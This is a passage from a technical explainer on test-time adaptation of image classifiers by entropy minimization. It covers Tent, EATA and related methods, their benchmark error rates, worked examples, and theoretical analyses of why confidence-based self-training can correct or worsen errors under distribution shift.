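L = mean entropy + Σ_k p̂_k ln p̂_k

Here p̂ is the average prediction over the target data. The second term is lowest when the model predicts all classes equally often. Suppose a two-class model is certain about two images. The loss is 0 if it puts both in the same class and −0.69 if it puts them in different classes, whereas entropy alone is 0 in both cases.

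SHOT freezes the final classifier and adapts the entire feature extractor. It works offline, over several passes through the data. Liang and colleagues noticed that even the combined loss can turn an uncertain prediction, such as (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), into a confident wrong one. They therefore added pseudo-labels that assign each image to the class whose average features it most resembles.

### Experiments

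The experiments in the Tent paper compared Tent with BN adaptation and an unadapted source model. The table gives the percentage of images that the networks misclassified. The CIFAR results are for offline adaptation at the highest corruption severity, and the ImageNet-C results are averages over all severities.

| Test set | Source model | BN adaptation | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
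| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 |
| ImageNet-C, online | not given | 49.9 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-C, offline | not given | not given | 42.3 |

On CIFAR-10-C, recomputing the normalization statistics accounts for 23.5 of the 26.5 points of improvement, and minimizing entropy accounts for the other 3. The entropy step contributes more on the harder test sets. Its small share on CIFAR-10-C is consistent with the 2026 study by Guha Majumdar and Saha, in which Tent gained 13.3 points and BN adaptation gained 12.2 over all 75 conditions.

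Tent also did better on the two CIFAR benchmarks than methods that used the source data. One of them, test-time training with an extra rotation task, had errors of 17.5% and 45.0%. On ImageNet-C, the best previous result was an error of 47.4%, from training with adversarial noise and stylized images.

Wang and colleagues also tested larger shifts than image corruptions. A network trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, misclassified 18.2% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. BN adaptation lowered this error to 15.7%. Tent lowered it to 10.0% after one pass through the test data, 8.2% after ten and 6.5% after a hundred. On MNIST-M, which puts the digits on colored backgrounds, BN adaptation left the error at 39.7%, and Tent lowered it only to 37.0%. A domain adaptation method with access to the source data reached 22.2%.

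Another experiment was closer to the car example. A network trained on images from the video game GTA had to classify every pixel of real street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Its score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, rose from 28.8% to 31.4% with BN adaptation and to 35.8% with Tent. When Tent adapted to one image at a time for ten steps, and the network was reset after each image, the score was 36.4%. A single image is enough because the network makes a prediction for every pixel, so one street scene is effectively a large batch.

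Tent failed on the reverse digit task, adapting from MNIST to house numbers. The network trained on MNIST misread 71.3% of the house numbers before adaptation and 79.8% after it. Because the initial error was so high, most of the predictions that Tent made more confident were wrong. Methods that trained on source and target data together reduced the error to 45.5% and 38.7%.

Tent also brought no improvement on ImageNet-V2, where BN adaptation had not helped either, or on CIFAR-10.1, a similarly re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set. Adjusting normalization layers may not be able to correct the shift in these images.

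Entropy minimization can help when new statistics alone do not. A ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images gained nothing from BN adaptation, but *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* reports that entropy minimization lowered its mean corruption error from 51.7 to 40.8. For an ordinary ResNet-50, entropy minimization lowered the error from 76.7 to 51.6, while BN adaptation lowered it only to 62.2. These results depended on using the four tuning corruptions to choose the learning rate and the number of passes. The models collapsed with too many passes.

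### Which parameters to adapt

Wang and colleagues chose γ and β because they are few and have a simple, linear effect on each channel. The other weights are the only record of the source data that a deployed system has, and changing them could destroy what the network learned.

Experiments tested this choice by removing or replacing parts of the method. Keeping the normalization statistics from training increased errors. Updating only the last layer helped at first, but accuracy fell again as optimization continued. Updating all the parameters never improved accuracy over the unadapted source model.

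That last result does not hold for every loss and setting. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* repeated the comparison with a pseudo-labeling loss that limits the damage from wrong labels. Adapting the full ResNet-50 lowered the mean corruption error from 69.5 to 51.5, while adapting only γ and β lowered it to 48.9. For a vision transformer, adapting all weights worked better, lowering the error from 62.3 to 43.5, compared with 51.8 for the affine parameters alone. But that experiment used the transformer's self-supervised pretraining objective, so it doesn't show that minimizing entropy alone could safely update a whole transformer.

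Updating more than the scale and shift parameters may help when the difference between training and test data is larger. On VisDA-C, where networks train on rendered 3D models and then classify real objects, the source model's error was 56.1%. Tent lowered it to 45.6%, and to 39.6% when Wang and colleagues instead updated every layer except the final classifier, as SHOT does.

The kind of normalization layer matters too. On CIFAR-10-C, the error of a small residual network with batch normalization fell from 25.8% to 13.1%. On ImageNet-C, the mean corruption error of a large pretrained ResNet-50 with group normalization rose from 55.0 to 56.4. Group-normalized networks cannot benefit from new batch statistics, so any improvement must come from entropy minimization.

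To see how updating the scale and shift parameters affects the network's internal features, Wang and colleagues also plotted the features of noisy CIFAR-100 images and compared them with those of the clean images. BN adaptation moved the noisy features towards the clean ones. Tent moved them further from the clean ones, but closer to those of an oracle network that had adapted using the correct labels. A network can evidently recognize a noisy image without matching its features to those of a clean one, although this evidence is a visual comparison for a single type of corruption.

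The learned changes also work on images that were not used for adaptation. Wang and colleagues adapted one network on the CIFAR-100-C test images and another on the same number of separate corrupted images, and the two did equally well on the test images. Adapting on the full separate set, which was larger, reduced the test error from 37.3% to 34.2%.

Later work has tried smaller or different sets of parameters. *POEM* (2025) reports that updating only the normalization layers near the input works about as well as updating all of them. Niu and colleagues describe methods that select particular layers, channels or parameters, and note that these methods depend on reliably identifying the right ones. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) leaves the original network unchanged and trains small convolutional modules beside its early layers. *IMSE* (Baek, Yu and colleagues, 2026) factors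 each linear layer of a vision transformer into fixed directions and a strength for each, and adapts only the strengths.

*AcTTA* (2026) adapts the activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers, by changing their center and the slope on either side of it. This worked best with γ and β frozen in convolutional networks with batch normalization, but with γ and β adapted too in transformers with layer normalization. The usual choice of γ and β is therefore a reasonable default, but not the best for every network.

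### What channel-wise changes cannot express

The affine parameters can scale or shift each channel, but they can't combine channels. Suppose two channels have values a and b on a clear day, and fog adds half of the second channel to the first, so the values become a + 0.5b and b. To undo this, a layer must subtract half of the second channel from the first. Multiplying each channel by γ and adding β can't do this, because in matrix form γ is diagonal and the subtraction requires an off-diagonal entry.

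This limit applies to each normalization layer separately. Later layers mix channels using frozen weights, so changing γ in one layer can alter those mixtures, but only in ways the frozen weights allow.

In *MixTTA*, Jung, Kim and Lee (2026) argue that the limit on what γ and β can repair matters in practice. They compared the covariances between channels for clean and noisy images in a vision transformer. The difference grew with the severity of the noise and was largest in the early layers. But covariances also change when individual channels become stronger or weaker, so this measurement doesn't isolate the part of the shift that γ and β can't repair.

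Their proposal adds a mixing term to some of the normalization layers:

y = γ ⊙ x + (AB)ᵀx + β

The symbol ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication. For C channels, A is a C × r matrix and B is an r × C matrix, with r = 4 in the main experiments. In a layer with 768 channels, a full mixing matrix would have 589,824 entries, while A and B together have 6,144. B starts at zero, so the method begins as ordinary Tent.

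Two corrections constrain the added term. The first sets the diagonal of AB to zero, so that AB only mixes channels and γ alone scales each channel. The second weakens updates along the strongest direction in the mixed features. Without the second correction, A and B tend to reinforce each other's largest component until it dominates, and accuracy drops.

On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, Tent raised the transformer's average accuracy from 31.6% to 51.2%, and the mixing term raised it further, to 55.2%. Nearly all of the extra gain came from snow and frost, two corruptions on which Tent did badly. Accuracy rose by 39 points on snow, to 57.2%, and by 20 points on frost, to 41.6%, but fell by about four points on two kinds of noise. The mixing term may have helped on snow and frost mainly by preventing a breakdown, not by restoring relations between channels. The results for EATA, an extension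 of Tent that skips unreliable images, are better evidence for the original argument. The mixing term raised EATA's average accuracy only from 61.7% to 63.5%, but accuracy rose on all 15 corruptions.

Tent's accuracy varied with the size of the mixing term: it was 53.7% for r = 1, 55.2% for r = 4 and 54.6% for r = 16. When Jung and colleagues replaced γ with a full mixing matrix, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Simply adapting γ and β in more layers also made two stronger methods worse, so the benefit of the mixing term doesn't come from the number of parameters alone.

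The method was less dependable on a ResNet with group normalization. In fog, that network classified 34.0% of images correctly without adaptation, 3.5% with Tent, and 4.0% with Tent and channel mixing. For DeYO, another extension of Tent, the mixing term improved accuracy on 13 of the 15 corruptions but cut it in fog from 56.3% to 20.2%. Jung and colleagues attribute some losses in a separate test with skewed class frequencies to instability in the methods they extended. That explanation doesn't fit DeYO's result in fog, because DeYO had handled fog well without the mixing term.

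## Why minimizing entropy can correct errors

An entropy step on one input's logits can only strengthen the model's current answer, so any correction must come from other inputs, through the shared parameters. In the car example, the trucks and buses that the model still recognizes in the fog change γ and β, and this may change its prediction for a truck it had missed.

### A worked example

One dimension and one shared parameter are enough to show this. Suppose that six test inputs lie at −1.5, −1, 0.2, 2, 3 and 4. The first three belong to class minus and the last three to class plus. The model gives class plus the probability

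p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(x + b)))

Adaptation can change only b, which acts like a β shared by all images. With b = 0, the boundary between the classes is at x = 0, so the model misclassifies the input at x = 0.2, giving the plus class a probability of 0.60.

Write z for the logit, 2(x + b). The derivative of one input's entropy with respect to b is −2z p(1 − p), which gives these values at b = 0:

| Input | True class | Probability of plus | Derivative of its entropy |
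|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | minus | 0.05 | +0.27 |
| −1 | minus | 0.12 | +0.42 |
| 0.2 | minus | 0.60 | −0.19 |
| 2 | plus | 0.98 | −0.14 |
| 3 | plus | 0.998 | −0.03 |
| 4 | plus | 0.9997 | −0.01 |

The derivatives sum to about +0.32, so descent lowers b and moves the boundary to the right. The input at 0.2 alone would move it left, but the inputs at −1.5 and −1 outweigh it. A step of size 1 moves the boundary to 0.32 and cuts the probability of plus at 0.2 from 0.60 to 0.44, which corrects the error. Further steps take the boundary to about 1.1, near the middle of the gap between 0.2 and 2. The total entropy falls from 1.34 to 1.05 nats.

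The model initially labels four of the six inputs plus, but the boundary moves in favor of minus, so the majority label does not decide the direction. The inputs at 3 and 4 have little effect on the boundary because their predictions are already almost certain. The input at −1 has the largest effect because its prediction is fairly certain but could still become much more so.

Without the inputs at −1.5 and −1, the derivatives sum to about −0.37, so descent raises b. A step of size 1 increases the probability of plus at 0.2 from 0.60 to 0.76, and every later step increases it further. The error grows because no confident example of class minus remains to push b down.

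### What the example depends on

The example works because the inputs form two clusters and the gap between them separates the classes. If the input at 0.2 belonged to class plus, the same steps would turn a correct answer into an error. In Grandvalet and Bengio's experiment with a class boundary through the middle of each cluster, the gap did not separate the classes, and the entropy term was useless. A shift can also push two clusters together. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, describes entropy minimization as a way of refining clusters and argues that when clusters merge, wrongly assigned images concentrate near the boundary.

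The boundary must also start in roughly the right place. In the example, gradient descent with small steps moves the boundary to 1.1 if it starts between about −1 and 2.9. If it starts outside that range, it moves away from the data until the model puts all six inputs in one class. The total entropy then approaches zero, well below the 1.05 nats of the correct solution. The correct solution is therefore only a local minimum, and it helps that gradient descent starts near it.

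Proofs about self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, need similar conditions. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) studies Gaussian classes that shift gradually. If the initial classifier is within 1/4 of the best one for the initial data, self-training ends at the best one for the final data. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) studies a classifier that relies partly on misleading features, such as a background that often accompanied one class in training. Self-training shrinks the weights on these features if the combined size of the weights is at most 0.5 at the start and the gradients satisfy certain bounds.

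Even among solutions that have not collapsed, low entropy doesn't identify the most accurate one. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO five times on zoom-blurred ImageNet images, adapting on one image at a time and changing only the random seed between runs. The final entropies lay between 0.241 and 0.249, but the accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy.

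Shamsi and colleagues propose adapting several copies of the normalization parameters and combining their predictions. When images were processed one at a time, this gave a vision transformer an average accuracy on ImageNet-C 2.2 points higher than DeYO did. The gain rose to 3.2 points when they also penalized the copies for responding similarly to changes in the input.

### Entropy as a substitute for the training loss

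Many losses reward confidence, and the worked example doesn't explain why one should choose entropy. Goyal, Sun and colleagues, in *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels* (2022), derive it from the loss that trained the source model. They consider losses of the form

L(h, y) = f(h) − y · h

where h is the vector of logits and y is the label, written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, has this form. It equals −ln p_k for the correct class k, which is ln Σ_j exp(h_j) − h_k, so f(h) = ln Σ_j exp(h_j).

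The derivation has three steps:

1. Assume that the network is flexible enough to fit each training example separately. Training then finds, for each label y, the h that minimizes f(h) − y · h. The minimum is −f\*(y), where f\* is the convex conjugate of f, meaning the largest value that y · h − f(h) can take.
2. At the minimum, the gradient with respect to h is zero, so ∇f(h) = y. A well-fitted model's own output therefore reveals the label.
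3. Substitute ∇f(h) for y in the loss. This gives the conjugate loss, f(h) − ∇f(h) · h, which contains no label.

For cross-entropy, the derivative of f with respect to h_i is exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j), which is the softmax probability p_i. The conjugate loss is then

ln Σ_j exp(h_j) − Σ_i p_i h_i = −Σ_i p_i (h_i − ln Σ_j exp(h_j)) = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

The first equality holds because the probabilities sum to one, and the second because the expression in brackets is ln p_i. The result is the prediction entropy that Tent minimizes. For the earlier logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the first term is 2.30 and the second is 1.50, so the entropy is 2.30 − 1.50 = 0.80.

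Ma and colleagues start from the same two terms in their rescaled loss. According to them, the term −Σ p_i h_i moves images towards their likely classes, and the logarithm limits this effect.

Replacing the true label with ∇f(h) in the training loss also gives the conjugate loss, so Goyal and colleagues call ∇f(h) a conjugate pseudo-label. For cross-entropy, this pseudo-label is the model's current softmax output. Unlike in soft pseudo-labeling, it is not held constant when computing the gradient.

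Entropy also equals the average cross-entropy loss when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the true labels. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 truck, 0.2 bus and 0.1 car for each of 100 images, of which 70 are trucks, 20 are buses and 10 are cars. The average cross-entropy with the true labels is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.80, the same as the entropy. If only 40 are trucks and the rest are buses, the average cross-entropy is 1.11, so entropy underestimates the loss.

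Equal losses can still have different gradients. In the first case, the gradients of the true loss with respect to the logits average to zero over the 100 images, because the predicted probabilities match the class frequencies, but minimizing entropy still raises the logit for truck. The gradients of the two losses point the same way only under further conditions, such as when the model is nearly certain and nearly always right.

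Goyal and colleagues claim only an approximation that holds when the source model is already close to the best model for the shifted data. Their derivation covers the fit to the training data and doesn't model the shift. They leave open which real shifts self-training can correct.

### Learning a loss from data

Goyal and colleagues arrived at this theory through an experiment. They trained a neural network to serve as the adaptation loss. The network took the logits for one image and returned a number, and they updated a classifier to minimize that number on corrupted images. After each update, they used labeled images to adjust the loss network so that the adapted classifier would make fewer errors.

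They learned the loss on the four CIFAR-10-C corruptions reserved for tuning and tested it on the standard 15, where its error was 12.35%, compared with 13.14% for Tent. When they varied one logit and plotted the learned loss, the curve closely resembled a constant multiplied by the entropy of softmax(h/T), where h is the vector of logits and T is a temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Adapting with this fitted entropy gave an error of 12.32%, so the learned loss was little more than a rescaled entropy.

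The learned loss still resembled entropy when the classifier's architecture changed, but it was close to a negative quadratic when the classifier was trained with squared loss. The theory predicts this quadratic, because for squared loss f(h) = ½‖h‖², so ∇f(h) = h and the conjugate loss is ½‖h‖² − ‖h‖² = −½‖h‖². On a classifier trained this way, adapting with the learned loss gave an error of 13.48%, compared with 14.57% for entropy.

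The loss network received only one image's logits at a time, so the experiment could not have found a loss that compares images, such as SHOT's diversity term. Entropy may be close to the best loss that treats each image separately and still be worse than one that uses the whole batch's logits together.

PolyLoss adds a small correction to cross-entropy. Its conjugate loss differs from entropy, so it gives another test of the theory. Classifiers trained with PolyLoss had the following errors after adaptation, with the temperature tuned on the two corruption benchmarks and fixed at 1 for the digits.

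| Test set | Entropy | Conjugate loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C | 38.2 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| House numbers to MNIST digits | 14.3 | 10.7 |

For ordinary classifiers, choosing the temperature well mattered more than replacing entropy with another loss. On CIFAR-100-C, adding a temperature lowered the error of entropy minimization from 41.2% to 36.1%. It lowered the error of a robust pseudo-labeling loss from 39.8% to 36.4%, so that loss no longer had an advantage over entropy. On ImageNet-C, the temperature improved entropy minimization by only 0.5 points. Choosing the temperature also required labeled images from validation corruptions, which are not available when a car meets unexpected fog.

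### A theorem for two Gaussian classes

*Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Wibisono, 2022) studies a case simple enough for a proof. Two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and their inputs x follow Gaussian distributions centered at μ and −μ, with the same variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w · x. Its error depends only on the angle between w and μ, and is lowest when they point the same way.

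The proof also assumes that the source classifier starts at an acute angle to μ, meaning it does better than chance on the shifted data. It further assumes that each gradient step averages over infinitely many unlabeled inputs, which removes sampling noise.

For the conjugate of the squared loss, −½(w · x)², descent multiplies the part of w at right angles to μ by 1 + ησ² at each step, where η is the learning rate. It multiplies the part along μ by the larger factor 1 + ησ² + η‖μ‖². The ratio of the second part to the first therefore grows exponentially, by a factor of

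1 + η‖μ‖² / (1 + ησ²)

per step. Suppose that ‖μ‖ = 2, σ = 1 and η = 0.1, and that w starts at 60 degrees to μ. The factor is 1.36. After five steps the angle is 20 degrees, and the error has dropped from 15.9% to 3.0%. After ten steps it is 2.3%, which is already about the lowest error possible. The classifier improves without labels because the inputs vary most along the line that joins the two classes, and descent turns w towards that line.

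The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is closer to Tent. With z = w · x, its conjugate loss is

ln cosh(z) − z tanh(z)

This is binary entropy up to a constant. The model gives class +1 the probability p = e^z / (e^z + e^(−z)), which is the same as 1 / (1 + e^(−2z)), and class −1 the probability q = 1 − p. Since e^z + e^(−z) = 2 cosh(z), we have ln p = z − ln(2 cosh z) and ln q = −z − ln(2 cosh z). The entropy is therefore

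−p ln p − q ln q = ln(2 cosh z) − (p − q)z = ln 2 + ln cosh(z) − z tanh(z)

because p − q = tanh(z). The constant ln 2 has no effect on the gradient, so descent on this conjugate loss is entropy minimization.

For this loss, Wang and Wibisono prove a weaker result. It applies only when σ = 0, which means every input lies exactly at μ or −μ, and when w · μ starts above 0.5, which means the model initially gives the correct class a probability of more than 73%. The ratio then grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Progress is slow because the entropy gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident.

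When σ = 0, a classifier that starts at an acute angle to μ already classifies every input correctly. The entropy result therefore shows that w turns towards the best direction, but not that this corrects any errors. The exponential result covers noisy classes and classification errors, but it applies to the squared loss.

Another limit of the theorem is that its classifier has no bias term, so the boundary always passes through the point halfway between the two classes, and adaptation can only rotate it. In the worked example, the boundary could slide past all the data and put every input in one class. The theorem's setup excludes this kind of collapse, so the theorem offers little insight into it.

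Minimizing entropy moves w towards μ only if the angle between them is acute at the start. Reversing w reverses every prediction but leaves every entropy unchanged, so a model that starts out wrong more often than right would move towards −μ instead.

The choice of pseudo-label also matters. Minimizing the squared loss with the hard labels +1 and −1 moves w · x towards those two values and then stops, even if w still points partly in a useless direction. Wang and Wibisono prove that this method can fail to align w with μ even without noise. In their simulations with noisy classes and finite batches, conjugate labels gave lower errors than hard labels for all three losses tested.

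### Whether confident, correct images do the teaching

The worked example suggests that correct predictions fix incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues motivated Tent with a similar observation, that low-entropy predictions tend to be right. Several later methods also filter out images with uncertain predictions.

Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, tested this idea on ImageNet images with Gaussian noise of medium severity. They split the images into an adaptation set and a set for measuring accuracy. They then removed from the adaptation set every image whose true class was among the model's top k guesses. With k = 1, this removed all the images that the model initially got right, or 45% of the dataset. The removed images had a mean entropy of 1.85 nats, compared with 2.84 for the whole dataset.

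| Images removed before adaptation | Accuracy gain on separate images |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4 points |
| True class was the top guess | 10.5 points |
| True class was in the top ten | 7.9 points |

A model that adapted only on images it initially misclassified kept about 85% of the gain from adapting on all images. Removing images with low-entropy predictions, whether right or wrong, had a similarly small effect. Correctly classified images may help a little, although some of the difference could come from having fewer images to adapt on.

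The worked example predicts the opposite result. If we remove the correctly classified inputs, only the one at 0.2 remains, and minimizing entropy makes that wrong prediction more confident. But a real network has 1,000 classes and thousands of shared parameters. Its errors may be scattered enough that their pushes towards particular wrong classes partly cancel, while changes that help separate noisy images in general add up. Press and colleagues examined how the images group together inside the network, but did not test this explanation.

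### Two phases of clustering

Press and colleagues tracked each image's embedding, the vector of features that the network passes to its final layer, while Tent adapted a ResNet-50 for up to 50,000 steps. They used images from 16 broad categories, about 20% of ImageNet, and grouped the embeddings into 16 clusters with the k-means algorithm. They then measured two quantities:

- The silhouette score compares each embedding's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It is high when clusters are tight and far apart.
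- The shift distance measures how far the clusters have moved from the clean data. Each cluster center is paired with the mean embedding of one class of clean ImageNet images, in the way that makes the average distance smallest, and that average is the shift distance.

Accuracy first rose and then fell. While it rose, the clusters tightened and stayed close to the class means of the clean images. Across the corrupted datasets, the change in silhouette score had a correlation of 0.70 with the change in accuracy. As accuracy fell, the clusters drifted away from those means, and the change in shift distance had a correlation of −0.79 with the change in accuracy. The number of steps before accuracy began to fall varied between datasets.

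Tighter clusters therefore don't guarantee higher accuracy. The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases across both phases, including cases in which accuracy fell. The final layer is frozen and still assigns labels based on the features' original positions, so a tight cluster that has moved can receive the wrong label. This explanation fits the correlations, but the experiment didn't vary drift separately, so it doesn't prove that drift causes the loss of accuracy.

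In Wang and colleagues' plots, Tent moved features away from those of clean images, which seems to conflict with the shift-distance result. But the shift distance compares only the centers of 16 clusters, so individual features could change a lot while the centers stayed near their original positions.

Press and colleagues compare entropy minimization to expectation-maximization, a standard clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and improving the clusters. The forward pass corresponds to the assignment and the gradient step to the improvement. Ordinary clustering keeps the data fixed, but Tent's updates also move the embeddings, which allows them to drift. In a small simulation with movable points, well-placed initial centers led to the right clusters, while misplaced centers produced good clusters at first but later mixed the classes.

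The clustering account also suggests a way to estimate accuracy without labels. If a model handles a dataset well, its embeddings should already form good clusters, and adaptation should change few predictions. Press and colleagues adapted a model for 1,000 steps and counted how many of 1,000 images changed class, giving more weight to changes in predictions that had been confident. They converted the count x into an accuracy with a curve fitted to labeled datasets:

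accuracy = 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66

A count of 100 thus predicts an accuracy of about 47%. Across 23 kinds of test data, the estimates were off by 5.75 points on average, compared with 8.17 for the best earlier method. The largest average error, on the natural photographs of ImageNet-A, was 21.6 points.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, hardly any predictions changed during adaptation, and the estimates were off by 16.6 points on the ordinary validation images. Earlier work also found that Tent kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10 even after 100 million images. Experiments on CIFAR-10 alone would therefore not reveal the second phase.

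### Neural collapse

Neural collapse, a pattern found in research on trained networks, gives a reason why clusters might form near the right places. It tends to develop when training continues after a network has stopped making errors on its training set. The embeddings of each class move closer to their mean, and the class means spread out at equal angles. Each class's weights in the final layer line up with its mean, and the network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

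Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend this description to single images. They measure the distance between an embedding h and the final-layer weights w_j of class j after scaling both to length 1:

d_j = ‖ h/‖h‖ − w_j/‖w_j‖ ‖

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1.41 if they are at right angles. In the networks tested, the distance to the correct class's weights shrank steadily during late training, and there is a proof that it tends to zero.

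Corruption undoes this alignment. On ImageNet-C, the embeddings of misclassified images lay far from the weights of the correct class and closer to those of a wrong one. The gap between the two distances widened as noise or snow became more severe. Minimizing entropy makes a prediction more confident, which tends to pull the embedding towards the weights of the predicted class. This restores the alignment from training if the prediction is right, but moves the embedding further from the weights of the correct class if it is wrong.

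Chen and colleagues give partly circular evidence that misalignment is the main cause of errors under shift. If the final layer has no bias and all its weight vectors have the same length, the predicted class is by definition the closest one, so every misclassified image must lie closer to a wrong class than to the right one. The fact that the gap grows with severity is more informative, because it shows that stronger corruption produces errors that are further from being corrected.

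NCTTA adds a loss that pulls each embedding towards the weights of one or more top-ranked classes and away from those of the rest. It ranks the classes by a mixture of predicted probability and distance, because the top prediction alone is unreliable under severe shift. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, a vision transformer's average accuracy was 38.9% without adaptation, 51.9% with Tent and 66.5% with NCTTA.

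Much of that margin came from snow and frost, on which Tent scored below 20% and NCTTA about 68%. EATA, which has no alignment loss, reached 63.9%. The role of alignment is also hard to isolate from tests of the separate components. Adding the alignment loss to plain entropy minimization raised accuracy by 3.7 points, from 51.1% to 54.8%. Removing it from the full method, which also filters and weights images, lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 53.2%. On CIFAR-10-C, the same removal lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

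## Choosing which test samples to learn from

Tent learns from every image in a batch, including those the network can barely classify. In the car example, one foggy image may show a recognizable truck and the next only a gray blur. Making the network more confident about the blur may do harm. Several later methods therefore update the network using only selected images, but still predict a class for every image.

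An image can be left out because it is unreliable or because it is redundant. It is reliable if its gradient is likely to improve the model, and redundant if it adds nothing to the updates already made. If a car waits behind a truck for a minute, its camera records hundreds of clear, nearly identical images, which are reliable but mostly redundant. An image of a shape obscured by fog may be unlike any earlier image and still be unreliable. A reliable image need not be classified correctly, because an image with a wrong prediction can still move the shared parameters in a useful direction.

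### EATA's two filters

In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced EATA, which has a filter for each of these reasons. They first ran Tent on noisy ImageNet images, adapting on only those with the lowest entropy or only those with the highest, and measured accuracy on all the images. Low-entropy images contributed more, and adding images with very high entropy lowered accuracy.

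EATA therefore skips every image whose entropy H reaches a threshold E₀, and weights the others:

weight = exp(E₀ − H) if H < E₀, and 0 otherwise

The threshold is E₀ = 0.4 ln C, or 40% of the maximum entropy for C classes. This is 0.92 for 10 classes and 2.76 for 1,000. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes assigns a probability of 0.7 to truck, 0.2 to bus and 0.1 to car, and almost nothing to the rest. The entropy is 0.80, so the image gets a weight of exp(2.76 − 0.80) = 7.1. An image with an entropy of 2.5 gets a weight of 1.3, and one with an entropy of 3 gets a weight of 0.

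The weights partly make up for the weak entropy gradient near certainty. Without them, the gradient for the truck prediction is about six times as large as the gradient for the prediction (0.99, 0.005, 0.005). With them, it is less than three times as large.

Niu and colleagues compared thresholds on severe Gaussian noise, one of the 15 test corruptions, and found that 0.4 to 0.5 times ln C worked well. Lower thresholds left too few images to learn from, and higher thresholds included harmful images.

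For redundancy, EATA keeps a running average m of past predictions:

m ← 0.1 × ȳ + 0.9 × m

Here ȳ is the mean prediction over the images it used from the latest batch. EATA compares each new prediction p with this average by their cosine similarity,

cos(p, m) = p · m / (‖p‖ ‖m‖)

and skips the image if the cosine reaches a cutoff. Niu and colleagues set the cutoff to 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet.

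Suppose a network with ten classes has recently been given many trucks, so that m gives truck 0.55 and each other class 0.05. A fully confident prediction of "truck" has a cosine of 0.96 with m, so EATA skips it. A fully confident prediction of "bird" has a cosine of 0.09, so EATA uses it. The filter compares only predictions, so it can't distinguish a new view of a truck from a repeated one.

EATA also penalizes changes to the affine parameters that matter most on source data, so that the model stays accurate on clean images. EATA-C, a later version listed in the 2026 survey by Niu and colleagues, also estimates and calibrates the model's uncertainty.

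### Gains in accuracy and computation

The table gives the percentage of images that the networks misclassified and the number of images that EATA used for its updates. Tent uses every image.

| Test set | Source model | Tent | EATA without the penalty | EATA | Images EATA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | 82.0 | 57.4 | 51.9 | 52.2 | 25,150 of 50,000 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.8 | 57.7 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 14,800 of 30,000 |
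| CIFAR-10-C, all severities | 28.4 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 19.7 | 8,153 of 10,000 |

On severe Gaussian noise, most of the gain in accuracy over Tent came from the entropy filter and its weights, while the redundancy filter mainly saved computation. Tent had an error of 71.6% and used 50,000 backward passes. Adding the entropy filter and its weights lowered these to 65.7% and 26,694. Adding the redundancy filter as well lowered them to 65.0% and 19,121.

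Every image that passes the filters has a weight above 1, which acts like a higher learning rate. Niu and colleagues checked whether this explained the gain by running Tent with higher learning rates on the same noise. Quadrupling the rate raised the error slightly, to 72.2%, and a tenfold increase raised it to 87.1%.

EATA saved less time than one would expect from the number of images it skipped. On one graphics processor, Tent took 113 seconds for 50,000 images and EATA took 102. The software could not compute gradients for only part of a batch, so EATA had to run the selected images through the network a second time.

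### A study in which EATA barely adapted

EATA did much worse in Guha Majumdar and Saha's 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10-C. The table covers all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, and two of them individually.

| | BN adaptation | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the source model, in points | 12.17 | 13.29 | 12.25 |
| Conditions with lower accuracy than the source model | 7 | 6 | 7 |
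| Change on the mildest brightness corruption, in points | −0.79 | −1.14 | −0.89 |
| Accuracy on severe impulse noise (source model: 27.08%) | 63.73% | 66.96% | 63.96% |

Tent and EATA did harm mostly on the same mild corruptions where BN adaptation did. Replacing the normalization statistics probably causes most of this harm, since all three methods do it and BN adaptation does nothing else. On the mildest brightness corruption, this replacement accounts for 0.79 of the 1.14 points that Tent lost.

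EATA's accuracy differed on average by only 0.09 points from BN adaptation's, but by 1.08 points from Tent's. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that filtering for reliability left too few images to learn from. The redundancy cutoff is a more likely reason, though they did not test it. They used Niu and colleagues' ImageNet value of 0.05 instead of the CIFAR-10 value of 0.4.

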